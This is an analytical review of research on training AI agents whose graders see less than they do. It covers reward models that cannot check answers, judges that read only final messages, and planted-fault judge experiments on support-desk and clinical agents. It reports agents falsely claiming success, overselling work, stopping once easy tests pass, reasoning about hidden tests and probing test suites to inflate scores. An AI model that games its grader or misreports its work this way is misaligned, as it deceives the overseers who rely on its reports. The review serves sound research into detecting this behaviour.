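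A heavier penalty for false claims doesn't help the judge tell them from true ones. If a false claim were worth −9, every claim would score 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, which is less than an admission of failure would score. Training would then discourage true claims as strongly as false ones, and an agent that had completed the task would score higher by denying it.

A sensible judge might trust claims of success less as false ones become more common. Lang and colleagues prove that an evaluator who knows the agent's policy exactly and reasons perfectly about the environment values every policy at its true return, although they call these conditions unrealistic. In the example, this evaluator would give each claim from the agent that always claims success a 70% chance of being true, so each would score 0.4. Claims from the agent that admits its failures would score 1, and that agent would average 0.7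 overall, so the evaluator would correctly prefer it.

But GRPO compares runs of a single policy, so the grader believes their claims to the same degree. While the agent claims success every time, a claim scores 0.4 and a rare admission of failure scores 0, so training keeps discouraging admissions. Training favors admissions only when fewer than half of the agent's claims are true.

### What changes when the agent writes the evidence

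In the model of Lang and colleagues, observations depend only on the state of the environment, not directly on the agent's actions. The paper leaves out, as a more speculative problem, an AI system that manages someone's savings and falsely assures them that their value is rising. An agent that ends its work with a report is much like that system, since it also tells the user about its own results.

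The mathematics can accommodate this if the state includes whatever the agent has written, as in the example with the 0.8 judge. But the agent has more freedom in that example than in the CUDA one. The installation agent can suppress an error, but a failed installation never produces a success message, so the evaluator is right to trust one. An agent that writes its own final message can claim success after any outcome. It can also vary its wording. If some phrasings raise the judge's belief from 0.8 to 0.9, claims phrased that way score 0.8 instead of 0.6, and training would favour them whether or not they were true.

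The theory gives a reason to expect agents to make false claims when the judge sees only their message and not the work it describes. Training experiments are needed to measure how strongly real language models respond to this incentive.

### Testing information parity

Information parity gives the grader everything relevant that the agent saw and did. If the agent falsely claims that a refund went through, a competent grader sees the payment tool's error message and assigns the claim a probability near 0. The false claim therefore scores about −1, compared with 0 for admitting that the refund failed.

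Real judges miss some errors. Suppose a transcript judge scores a claim 1 if it accepts it and −1 if it rejects it, and that it rejects 70% of false claims and 10% of true ones. A true claim then scores 0.8 on average and a false one −0.4, so an agent that has failed does better to admit it. The gap of 1.2 is twice the judge's paired discrimination, which is 70% minus 10%. For a judge that sees only the message, the gap is zero.

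Giving the judge the same information as the agent does not help with facts that neither saw, such as a transfer that fails after the run. It is also not always necessary, since a state check can catch a false refund claim without the agent's tool outputs.

A grader can also have information that the agent lacks. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the judge scores answers against a source passage that the model being trained never sees. *Graders should cheat* (2025) gave judges reference answers, rating guidelines and descriptions of images. With this help, two Gemini models outperformed human graders on the Vibe-Eval benchmark. Both papers suggest that developers should give the judge whatever helps it decide, even if the agent never had it. But both deal with single answers, so they do not show that a reference answer would be enough for judging a long transcript.

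A judge can also see the evidence without understanding it. For example, an agent might speed up a banking report by storing copies of customers' balances, with the result that the report occasionally shows an out-of-date balance when two updates arrive at nearly the same moment. The transcript contains every line of the change, but the judge doesn't recognise the flaw and gives the work a 0.8 probability of being sound. For this fault, reading the full transcript is no better than reading only the final message.

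Lang and colleagues' Theorem 4.5 also applies to a judge that sees the whole run and misreads it, because the proof doesn't require the evaluator's belief to be accurate, even when the observations reveal everything. Training makes the problem worse if it shifts the agent's failures towards the kinds that the judge misreads. A judge that rejects 70% of false claims overall may reject nearly all of those with a plain error message and almost none of those with a subtle flaw. The risk is greatest when a developer pairs a strong agent with a cheaper judge.

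### Asking the agent what it knows

If the judge cannot interpret the evidence, it could question the agent. Lang and colleagues suggest this as one way to bring the evaluator closer to full observation, but getting truthful answers is difficult. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a model trained to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, together with a planner that picks actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some actions would tamper with the cameras. The model's internal workings may represent the tampering even though nothing in the footage reveals it. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training the model to report such facts.

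Adding a component that answers questions, and rewarding it on cases where people already know the answer, may not reveal what the agent knows. According to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center, this training could produce either a "direct translator", which converts what the model represents into terms people understand, or a "human simulator", which works out what a person would conclude from the visible evidence and gives that as its answer. Whenever the person's conclusion is correct, the two give the same answer and earn the same reward. They differ only when the person would be wrong, which is when the developer needs the answer.

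Likewise, if the developer asks the banking agent whether its change has flaws and rewards answers that agree with the judge, the agent can get full marks by predicting the judge's opinion. When asked about the balances, it will say the change is sound.

ARC considers the problem especially hard under severe "ontology mismatch", when the AI's concepts don't match human ones. An error message from a payment tool involves no such mismatch. The flaw in the balances is an intermediate case, since an expert could explain it to the judge.

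Researchers have proposed ways to favour the direct translator, and ARC has answered many of them with counterexamples. Some proposals add tasks that involve predicting human judgements, on the theory that a human simulator would make those tasks easier. ARC's *ELK prize results* objects that training could produce a disguised simulator that doesn't help with the added tasks, so the test would not show the developer which kind of component they had. Others hope that additional sensors or experiments would expose tampering with any one sensor, but ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes cases that ARC thinks would defeat this approach.

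These counterexamples concern very capable systems because ARC is looking for methods that work in the worst case. They give little reason to doubt that a database lookup will catch a false refund claim today, but they matter more when an agent can influence several of the measurements that determine its reward. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* treats that situation as a special case of ELK and provides datasets for testing methods that detect it.

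For an agent developer, ELK mainly affects how to train the agent to answer questions about its own work. The developer can plant faults in some runs, so that the truth is known, and reward the agent for reporting them. If the judge would have spotted a fault anyway, a direct translator, which answers truthfully, and a human simulator, which predicts the judge's opinion, earn the same reward. Faults that the judge would miss distinguish the two, but only for the kinds of fault that the developer knows how to plant.

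## Training experiments in which the grader saw less than the agent

Lang and colleagues' theory predicts which way training pushes an agent that sees more than its grader, but not how far it pushes real language models. Most of the evidence on the size of this effect comes from models that write a single answer or advise a customer, not from agents that use tools.

### Convincing wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on question answering and programming. The questions came from QuALITY, a dataset about passages that average 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The programming problems came from the APPS benchmark, where a program counts as correct if it passes every unit test. Each problem has 34 tests on average.

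Human ratings were too expensive to collect for every attempt, so the researchers trained on cheaper substitutes. For question answering, they used two reward models, which learn to predict human ratings. One was trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments for this kind of question, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, where users pick the better of two chatbot replies. For programming, evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators.

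Wen and colleagues then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computing or electronics to judge the models' work before and after training. The readers had three minutes per question and could see the full passage. The programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. None of them knew which model had produced the work.

| | Question answering, reward model for this task | Question answering, general reward model | Programming |
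|---|---|---|---|
| Change in evaluators' approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. The false-positive rates cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of problems does not explain their rise. After training, readers accepted about two in three of these wrong answers, which is worse than guessing.

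After training, the model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more believable. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which incorrect programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

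The human evaluators had the evidence but little time to use it. Reading 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary speed. The reward models had a more basic limitation.

### What the reward model could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind these results. They found that both reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. Without the passage, no reward model could reliably tell a correct answer from a wrong one, though it could still reward arguments that sounded right.

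The model in training usually lacked the evidence too, because the code cut each passage off after 482 tokens. When Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions, it judged that about 86–88% of the shortened ones did not contain enough information to settle the question. In their rerun of the original code, the trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The model Wen and colleagues started from already chose B 88.5% of the time.

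Chandna and colleagues regard the missing passage and the truncation as major bugs. Wen and colleagues reply that limited information was part of the design, since real evaluators also work without checking everything. Their first author points to earlier experiments in which human judges weren't shown the whole story. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help in checking an argument, and object that the paper never mentions the restriction. An appendix to the paper does list the reward models' inputs without the passage. But it also omits the passage from the trained model's inputs, even though that model received the opening part, so a reader could not tell from the list which model saw what.

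To test the effect of these problems, Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward model. They gave the passage to both models, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 because it accepts longer inputs, and asked the model to reason before answering. This time, accuracy and the training reward rose together. Accuracy went from 49% to 72% during training, compared with about 52% to about 50% in the original experiment.

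They then went back to omitting and shortening passages but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as they expected, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. This weakens their claim that the missing information was entirely responsible for that pattern, since the newer model or the new prompts also removed it. The new prompts describe a system that marks whether each quotation appears word for word in the story. If that system stayed in place, it could have reduced the reward for invented quotations.

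Chandna and colleagues' test also detects reward hacking only if accuracy falls. It would miss a model that became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed at 50%, although that model would mislead people more often. Wen and colleagues' measure would catch it, because it is based on whether approval rises faster than correctness. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, so they do not know whether people found the retrained model's wrong answers more convincing.

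### What remains of the result

The question-answering experiments are a poor example of an agent that knows more than its grader, because on most questions neither model had enough information to know the answer. They show what happens when a model has to argue for a guess to a judge that can't check it. This is closer to an agent that did no work and claimed success than to one that hid a known failure.

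The corrected run doesn't isolate the effect of what the grader saw either, because it gave the passage to both the trained model and the reward model. Some of the improvement in accuracy must come from the trained model being able to read the story. An experiment that isolated this effect would give the trained model the full passage every time and vary only what the reward model received.

Wen and colleagues ran a control in which they based the reward on the true answer or, for programs, the full set of tests. Correctness improved, and evaluators' false-positive rates rose much less than with the substitute rewards. This supports the view that the substitute rewards caused the misleading arguments. But for question answering, the control's reward did not depend on the argument, so training did not encourage persuasiveness, and evaluators often ended up unsure. The control therefore can't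 separate the effect of a grader that lacks information from the effect of grading arguments at all.

The programming result is more reliable because its training reward was a working check, though one with poor coverage (two tests out of about 34), and the model could usually read the problem it had to solve. Chandna and colleagues found that the training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged denser programs. They did not rerun this training, so the size of the effect is uncertain. For now, the rise in false positives from 29.6% to 47.9% is reasonable evidence that training on a few predictable tests produces programs that pass similar tests and fail others.

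### Rating advice before and after the purchase

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a setting in which the model knew more than its evaluator. A chatbot advised a customer choosing among three products. The chatbot could see a table of the products' features and prices, but the customer had to rely on its advice. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, decided whether to buy, and compared pairs of conversations to provide the training signal.

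In the ordinary RLHF condition, the simulated customer judged the service right after the conversation. In the hindsight condition, it first learned something about how the purchase turned out, such as whether the product met its requirement. The researchers scored the true result separately: 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the product failed to meet the requirement, and otherwise the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid.

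When customers rated the conversation immediately, their satisfaction rose throughout training while the true score fell below zero, meaning that on average they would have done better to buy nothing. When customers learned the outcome before rating, satisfaction and the true score both rose, and the true score became positive. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings told a customer that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, although none did. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that none did.

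This is stronger evidence about missing information than the question-answering results, because the chatbot had the facts and only the evaluator's information changed. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern in restaurant recommendations and course advice. But the customers were simulated, their choices were simple, and a chatbot has fewer ways to influence a rating than an agent that makes dozens of tool calls.

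Their explanation also suggests that a grader needs extra evidence the agent's reply cannot affect. They argue that the outcome shown to the customer can come from the AI's own simulation and still remove the incentive to exaggerate, as long as the chatbot's advice cannot distort that simulation. In the refund example, a judge could check a database record, because the agent's reply does not change what the record contains.

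### Models that reason about how they will be scored

Training can favour misleading work even when the agent doesn't know what its grader checks. An agent that can predict the checks has another way to raise its score.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, measured how often a model engages in "metagaming", which they define as reasoning about rewards, grading or monitoring that lie outside the scenario it has been given. They examined saved versions of a model from part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. On tests of alignment, which look for behaviour such as deception, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. That share stayed at zero on tests of engineering ability, but metagaming overall increased on both kinds of test.

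In one of their scenarios, which closely resembles a false success, the agent gets an impossible software task and is tested on whether it submits a change while claiming to have finished. In one run, the model considered in its reasoning whether hidden tests would detect how it had got around the requirements. Metagaming appeared in 62.1% of runs of this scenario near the end of the capability training, and in 58.3% of runs with the deployed version of o3.

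More reasoning about graders did not necessarily mean more misconduct. In a scenario about falsifying survey answers, the model increasingly discussed oversight and reward, but its misconduct rate ended about where it began. Successful reward hacking in the training environments also stayed very low. These measurements depend on the model's written reasoning and on another model to classify it. In a scenario about falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of capability training and deployment, while misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for the intended reasons or only stopped writing about the grader.

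*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares two copies of the same model, fine-tuned on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a behaviour and the developer opposes it. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. Both copies are then given the same task, and the method compares their actions, so it doesn't rely on written reasoning. A large difference in the direction the grader prefers means that the model's behaviour depends on what it has learned to expect the grader to reward, which the paper calls reward-seeking.

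In symbols, if G is the grader, D the other party and f the behaviour, the gap is

R(G prefers f, D opposes f) − R(G opposes f, D prefers f)

where R is the share of runs in which the model does f. The reversal matters because a model that learns only that graders like a certain coding style may reasonably infer that users like it too. Setting the two parties against each other removes this explanation.

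The most striking test asked whether a model would break an explicit promise of honesty in order to complete a coding task.

| Version of o3, before safety training | Documents say the grader rewards task completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% broke the promise | 24% broke the promise | 16 points |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% broke the promise | 9% broke the promise | 78 points |

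Before reading any documents, the late version broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, so most of the difference between the two conditions came from the documents about a grader that rewards honesty. The early version's rates under both conditions were well below its starting point, which Højmark and colleagues attribute partly to the documents making honesty more prominent, whatever the grader prefers. They also found that sensitivity to the grader grew when averaged over 14 coding tests with harmless style choices, such as which kind of quotation mark to use.

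Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks it identified the right party each time. Another model, trained to cheat on tests, had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. All of these results come from coding and a few alignment scenarios, and the researchers limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

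Newer models show signs of similar behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training runs, even though the model never wrote about grading. They also cite tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite.

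None of this work compared graders that saw more with graders that saw less. It is relevant because a fixed, narrow view may be easy for an agent to predict. If an agent works out that the grader reads only its closing message, only the effort it puts into that message will be rewarded.

### Stopping when an easy test passes

*Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* (Fu, 2026) describes a possible practical consequence. While training and evaluating coding agents, Fu saw them reason about which tests the evaluation would probably run, write a couple of easy ones, and declare the task finished as soon as those passed. The agents left edge cases untested and did not meet the actual requirement. Agents that produced documents and other office work similarly handed back barely adequate results after very few steps.

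Fu distinguishes this from ordinary cheating. The agents did just enough to satisfy the grader they expected, without changing the tests' assertions, hard-coding the expected answers or tampering with the reward. A monitor that looks for tampering would probably miss this, because each step the agent takes is legitimate and the fault is the work it leaves undone.

These are one practitioner's observations, and Fu gives no figures for how often they occurred. The same applies to Fu's claims that the problem gets worse in larger and more capable models, and that forcing the agent to keep working, or improving its training examples, helps a good deal. The measurements in Fu's account come from other people's research. Fu cites the rise from 2% to 20.6% as evidence that ordinary capability training makes models more aware of evaluation, but those figures are for alignment tests. On engineering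 tests, which are closest to Fu's coding tasks, that kind of awareness stayed at zero. Metagaming increased on both kinds of test, which fits Fu's explanation better.

Fu cites an example from Google DeepMind's MONA, a method for training agents safely, that gives the idea some experimental support. An agent writes its own test and then the code to pass it, so its grade depends on evidence it wrote itself. It learns to test only that an empty list produces an empty list, then writes a function that always returns an empty list. The code passes the agent's test, but its accuracy on separate tests is very low.

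*Coding Agents Deliver What You Check, Not What You Requested* measures a similar failure outside training. In 18 runs, agents built software libraries under three conditions. The benchmark's official check was hidden from them in one condition and available during development in the other two. Without it, they produced real but incomplete libraries, because the unit tests they chose never covered the interactive behaviour the task required. The result matches Fu's description, but the cause may not. An agent could choose weak tests because it predicts a lenient grader, or because it's bad at choosing tests.

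### Training the same agent with different graders

The most direct experiment would be to train the same tool-using agent twice, once with a judge that reads only the final message and once with a judge that reads the full trajectory. A limited search found no such experiment from 2025 or 2026, though one may exist.

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the closest comparison for agents in *SeekJudge*. They trained agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface on three groups of OSWorld benchmark tasks: Chrome, presentation software and the operating system. One set of agents received its reward from the benchmark's own state checks, and each of the others from one of three judges that read the trajectory, including the researchers' own, SeekJudge. The table gives the agents' success on tasks they had not trained on, averaged over the three groups.

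| Source of the reward | Agent based on UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Agent based on Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| State check | 22.9% | 30.2% |
| CUAJudge | 24.5% | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 22.5% | 25.6% |
| SeekJudge | 28.0% | 31.6% |

Averaged over both agents, SeekJudge beat the state checks by 3.3 points, about 2.9 standard errors. CUAJudge and OS-Themis also read the trajectory, but they scored 1.7 and 2.5 points below the state checks. So reading the trajectory did not guarantee a better reward than a program that ignores it, and the quality of the judge mattered at least as much. The state checks had an advantage because Wan and colleagues used the same kind of check to measure success. Agents trained on the state checks did best on the training tasks but not on new ones, which suggests they learned something specific to those tasks or their checks.

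The evidence is still limited. Each group had only 12 to 24 training and test tasks, and Wan and colleagues estimated the standard error from three pairs of repeated runs. SeekJudge also gives graded scores and adds credit for individual steps, so its advantage may come from a more detailed reward rather than from the information it had. No judge read only the agent's final message.

A reward like the one in *ParaAgent* would be a good starting point for the missing experiment. Its judge gives an answer up to 1.5 points, but no more than 0 if the tool results don't support the answer's claims. If a task requires information from tools and the agent answers without any, it scores −0.5. A researcher could train the agent once with this judge and once with the tool results hidden from it, then compare the two agents' rates of false success using state checks that neither judge had seen. Both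 runs would need the same judge instructions, so that any difference came from the evidence. The judge would be affordable if the runs were short.

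## Faults that a final-message judge cannot see

Some faults in an agent's run never appear in its final message, and a judge that has not seen the rest of the run can miss those that do. The refund example includes each of the common faults.

| Fault | What the agent does | Its reply | Can a judge reading only the reply catch it? | Can a check of the order record catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
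| Skipped check | Refunds the correct €108 without checking eligibility | Same as on a correct run | No | No |
| Wrong action | Refunds €120 and reports €108 | Same as on a correct run | No | Yes |
| Work claimed but not done | Issues no refund and reports one of €108 | Same as on a correct run | No | Yes |
| Error left out | Fails to load the refund policy, guesses the amount and does not mention the failure | Same as on a correct run, if the guess is right | No | Only if the guess is wrong |
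| Invented promise | Refunds correctly and adds that a courier will call tomorrow | One extra sentence | Only if the promise sounds wrong | No |
| Early stop | Stops before the refund and says it is looking into the case | Plainly unfinished | Yes | Yes |

Mohammadi calls a fault "silent" if the case still ends with the right refund or escalation, and "loud" if it doesn't. These labels describe only the state of the environment, so a loud fault can leave the reply unchanged, as the €120 refund does.

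The table assumes a competent judge. Mohammadi's experiment measures how real judges perform on faults like these.

### Planting one fault at a time

Mohammadi avoided the errors in human labels by generating the runs in his simulated support desk. A script plays the agent and always follows the correct procedure. It handles six kinds of case: full-price refunds, refunds with a restocking fee, expired refund windows, non-refundable items, orders that belong to someone else, and orders the shop has already refunded. The last four should end in escalation.

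A second program takes a correct run, changes one step, and replays the altered sequence in a fresh copy of the environment. For example, if the changed step requests the policy on an item that doesn't exist, the lookup actually fails. The result is 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six fault types. Mohammadi knows which clean run each faulty run came from and which step is wrong.

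Two of the judges used the same model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. One read the request and the reply. The other read every step and had instructions to check each one against the procedure. The table gives each judge's recall (the share of faulty runs it flagged) and its paired discrimination, where +1.00 means it flagged every faulty run and none of the clean originals.

| Planted fault | Reply judge: recall | Reply judge: paired | Step judge: recall | Step judge: paired |
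|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | 34% | 0.00 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Requests the policy for an invented item | 34% | 0.00 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Refunds without the eligibility check | 74% | 0.00 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Refunds more than the check authorised | 76% | 0.00 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Stops early | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |

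The reply judge flagged 33 of the 100 clean runs, and the step judge flagged none.

### Recall without detection

In the top four rows, the reply after the planted fault matches the original character for character. The reply judge still flagged between 34% and 76% of these runs, because it would have flagged them without the fault too. Among clean runs, it flagged 13 of 17 full-price refunds, 10 of 17 refunds with a restocking fee and 10 of 16 cases where the shop had already refunded the order. It flagged none of the other 50 escalations.

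Recall differed by fault type because some faults could be planted only in certain runs. Mohammadi could plant a skipped check or an excessive refund only in runs where a refund was due, and the judge flagged those runs most often. He could plant a wrong lookup or an invented item in any run, and the judge flagged 34% of those faults, almost exactly its rate on clean runs. In all 151 pairs where the judge also graded the clean original, it gave both versions the same verdict, confidence and explanation.

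Even when the results are split into silent and loud faults, flag rates overstate how well the reply judge detects faults. The judge flagged 45% of silent faults and 84% of loud ones, but 55 of its 105 flags on loud faults were on runs whose reply had not changed. Its paired discrimination was +0.05 on silent faults and +0.39 on loud ones, and all of it came from invented promises and early stops.

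Recall can also change on the same input. Mohammadi ran the reply judge with the same prompt in August and again in October, the second time on a newer version of the software that serves the model. Recall on the four unchanged types fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, and flags on the 100 clean runs fell from 33 to 23. Paired discrimination was zero both times.

The most misleading recall came from a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, which was given the full steps and told to check each one. It flagged 397 of the 400 runs, which gave it both the highest recall of any judge (99%) and the highest false-alarm rate (100%). A developer who tested it only on faulty runs would have ranked it first.

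In three kinds of case, the reply judge flagged most correct refunds and no escalations, so an agent trained with a similar judge might learn to escalate cases that deserve a refund. Mohammadi did not test this, and the effect would depend on how the judge treats unwarranted escalations.

### Varying the view and the question separately

Mohammadi published his predictions, then ran all four combinations of view and instruction to separate the effect of what the judges saw from the effect of their instructions. He also added the 41 clean originals missing from the earlier set, so that every faulty run was paired with its clean original. This brought the number of clean runs to 141.

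| The judge sees | The judge must | Clean runs flagged | Paired, reply unchanged | Paired, reply changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 23% | 0.00 | +0.46 |
| Request and reply | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 | +0.49 |
| All steps | Judge the reply | 0% | +0.69 | +0.60 |
| All steps | Check each step | 0% | +1.00 | +0.53 |

When a fault leaves the final message unchanged, a stricter instruction does not help a judge that cannot see the agent's steps. If the judge can see them, telling it to check each step raises its paired discrimination from +0.69 to +1.00.

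The gap between those two figures comes from two fault types. The judge that saw the steps but had to grade the reply flagged all 100 runs with a missing eligibility check or an excessive refund. It flagged 32 of the 50 runs with an invented item and only 6 of the 50 in which the agent looked up the order twice and never read the policy. Those misses are hard to call errors, because the judge was told to report a fault only if the reply gave it a reason to, and the customer had received a correct reply. For this model at least, a developer who gives the judge full transcripts but still asks it to grade the reply would catch unauthorised payments and overlook careless research.

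The step judge's task is easier here than it would be in practice, because when the planted fault is an excessive refund, the reply still gives the authorised amount and so doesn't match the transcript. In a separate test, Mohammadi used Qwen2.5 as the agent, and it stated the amount it had actually refunded in all 20 of its refund replies. A real agent that overpaid would probably have stated the actual amount too. A reply-only judge would then have seen €120 but still not known that the shop had authorised €108.

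### Promises that nothing supports

Even the judge that saw every step caught few invented promises. Mohammadi added one of four sentences to a correct reply: that a replacement was on its way, that the agent had cancelled a subscription linked to the order, that the customer would receive a €10 voucher, or that a courier would collect the item. None of these appears in the tool outputs, and under the procedure in the judge's prompt, the agent must assert only what those outputs support.

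The step judge flagged the voucher all 8 times it appeared, but flagged the other three sentences in 1 of 42 runs. Its paired discrimination of +0.18 therefore reflects how often the voucher came up more than any general ability to check claims. In 39 of its 41 misses, the judge discussed the reply in its written explanation, and in at least 11 it mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it. In the subscription case, it went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run with a confidence of 0.92.

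Asking the model three times and taking the majority verdict did not help. It increased the grading time from about 10 seconds per run to 30, and for 32 of the 42 invented promises that the majority missed, none of the three attempts had raised a flag. Flagging a run if any attempt flagged it raised recall on invented promises to 36%, but also caused more false alarms.

Mohammadi gave the judge the same instruction with and without the agent's steps, and the steps made no measurable difference on the two faults that change the reply, early stops and invented promises. The judge could recognise most early stops from the reply alone, but it told few invented promises apart from their clean originals, with or without the steps. It seemed to treat the procedure as a list of actions to tick off, with the reply as the last item. A separate check that compares each claim in the reply with the tool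 outputs might do better, but Mohammadi did not evaluate one.

### Precision when faults are rare

Three-quarters of the runs in this experiment are faulty, far more than a developer would expect from a working agent. Mohammadi therefore calculated how often a flag would be correct if only 5% of runs were faulty. Out of 1,000 runs, 50 would be faulty. The reply judge would flag about 31 of those and about 314 good runs, so only 9% of its flags would be correct.

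The step judge raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, but that is too few runs to establish that its false-alarm rate is zero. The 95% confidence interval for the rate reaches 3.6%. At that rate, the judge would flag about 34 good runs alongside 43 faulty ones, for a precision of 55% rather than the 100% implied by the sample. Before relying on the judge, a developer would need to test it on many more clean runs to know which figure is closer.

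### Faults that a model made by itself

Planted faults can test what a judge catches, but they don't show which faults agents commit on their own. When Qwen2.5 ran 60 cases as the agent, Mohammadi's rule-based checker and a check of the final outcome found 13 failures, all of them early stops. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13, and the step judge flagged only 6. In all 7 that the step judge passed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote a reply that sounded like a resolution.

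This is the paper's best evidence for reading only the reply, but it is weak. The reply judge also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the checker passed, compared with 4 for the step judge. There were only 13 failures, and the same model acted as agent and judge. The checker can't detect wrong lookups or invented promises, so some of the 47 runs may have been faulty.

The results also come from only one simulated support desk and two small models, and each planted fault breaks one rule, while real runs often go wrong in several places. The zero for unchanged replies should hold, on average, for any judge that reads only the request and the reply. The +1.00 and the failure on invented promises may not carry over to larger judges. Mohammadi cites work by others that found similar faults elsewhere, including claims of success that did not match the state of the environment in two other agent benchmarks.

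### The same test on medical records

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, repeated the paired design with six judges of 8 to 120 billion parameters and agents that answered questions from electronic health records and placed orders for drugs, tests and referrals. Ghafouri started from 193 correct runs and made 416 faulty copies, each with one error, such as a dose ten times too high, a record from the wrong patient, or a required blood test that the agent never looked up. The table averages over the six judges, all of which were told to examine each step.

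| The judge sees | Paired, answer unchanged | Paired, answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The above and the agent's tool calls | +0.46 | +0.16 | 39% |
| The above and the records returned | +0.81 | +0.68 | 7% |
| The above and the agent's reasoning | +0.81 | +0.59 | 6% |

The zero in the "answer changed" column is a new result. Mohammadi's reply judge did well on one fault that changed the reply, the early stop, because the reply stated that the work was unfinished. Many of the changed answers in Ghafouri's test instead contain a plausible but false number, such as a laboratory value that contradicts the record. The judge has the number but no evidence that it is wrong, so in this kind of work the judge cannot see many of the faults that reach the message.

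Seeing the tool calls helped judges more than seeing the records did when an error left the answer unchanged, but the records accounted for most of the gain on errors that changed it. The records also reduced false alarms the most. A judge that sees an order for potassium, but not the blood test that prompted it, cannot tell whether the order is safe, and judges that saw the tool calls without the records still flagged 39% of correct runs.

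Showing judges the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it lowered their detection of misreported values by 18 points. Judges may be less likely to compare a value with the record after reading the agent's confident account of it. The study is limited because scripts produced 56 of the 193 correct runs, and because the simulated hospital server acknowledged orders without saving them, so the judges assessed proposed orders.

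### Full marks for doing nothing

The rubric, too, can rely on the agent's account. *How flawed RL environments can produce misleading AI agent scores* describes an example from Centific, a company that sells training environments, where Mukherji, Mantravadi and colleagues audited an office task. The agent had to go through a list of deals, open each pricing sheet, compare the margins with the contracts and write up the problems. The auditors ran two scripted agents. One did the work and made 75 tool calls. The other made none and wrote a paragraph claiming that everything was complete and verified.

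The agent that did nothing got full marks on four rubric lines, while the one that did the work scored zero on three of those four. The cheating script outscored the honest one on 13 of 16 tasks. It won only on rubric lines where a judge assessed the agent's prose.

Here the false claim earned a higher score than the true one, which is worse than the model in which both earn the same score. This is probably because the script wrote whatever the rubric rewarded, while the honest agent reported what it had found. An agent that came across this strategy in training would have a strong incentive to keep using it. Mukherji and colleagues now score rubrics from the state of the systems after the run, and give a claim with no matching action a lower score than saying nothing.

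They also found that their judge had been reading only the first 600 characters of each answer. Raising the limit to 2,000 characters changed the scores, so the reward had partly depended on where the text was cut off.

The account comes from a vendor with an interest in persuading customers that other people's environments are faulty, and it includes no data that outsiders could check. The cheating agents were scripts written to exploit the rubric, so the audit shows that an agent could get the reward for doing nothing, but not that a trained agent learned to do this.

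### Overselling in everyday use

Planted faults and scripted cheats don't show how agents behave on real work. Ryan Greenblatt, a heavy user, describes that behavior in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), which is mostly about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. He reports that the models often oversell their work, leave out problems and stop before they have finished.

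Several of Greenblatt's cases match faults in the refund table. He asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can switch to other work while it waits. The agent wrote new versions of most functions but left the program running the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its summary, the agent presented the leftover functions as a choice made for "backward compatibility". When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

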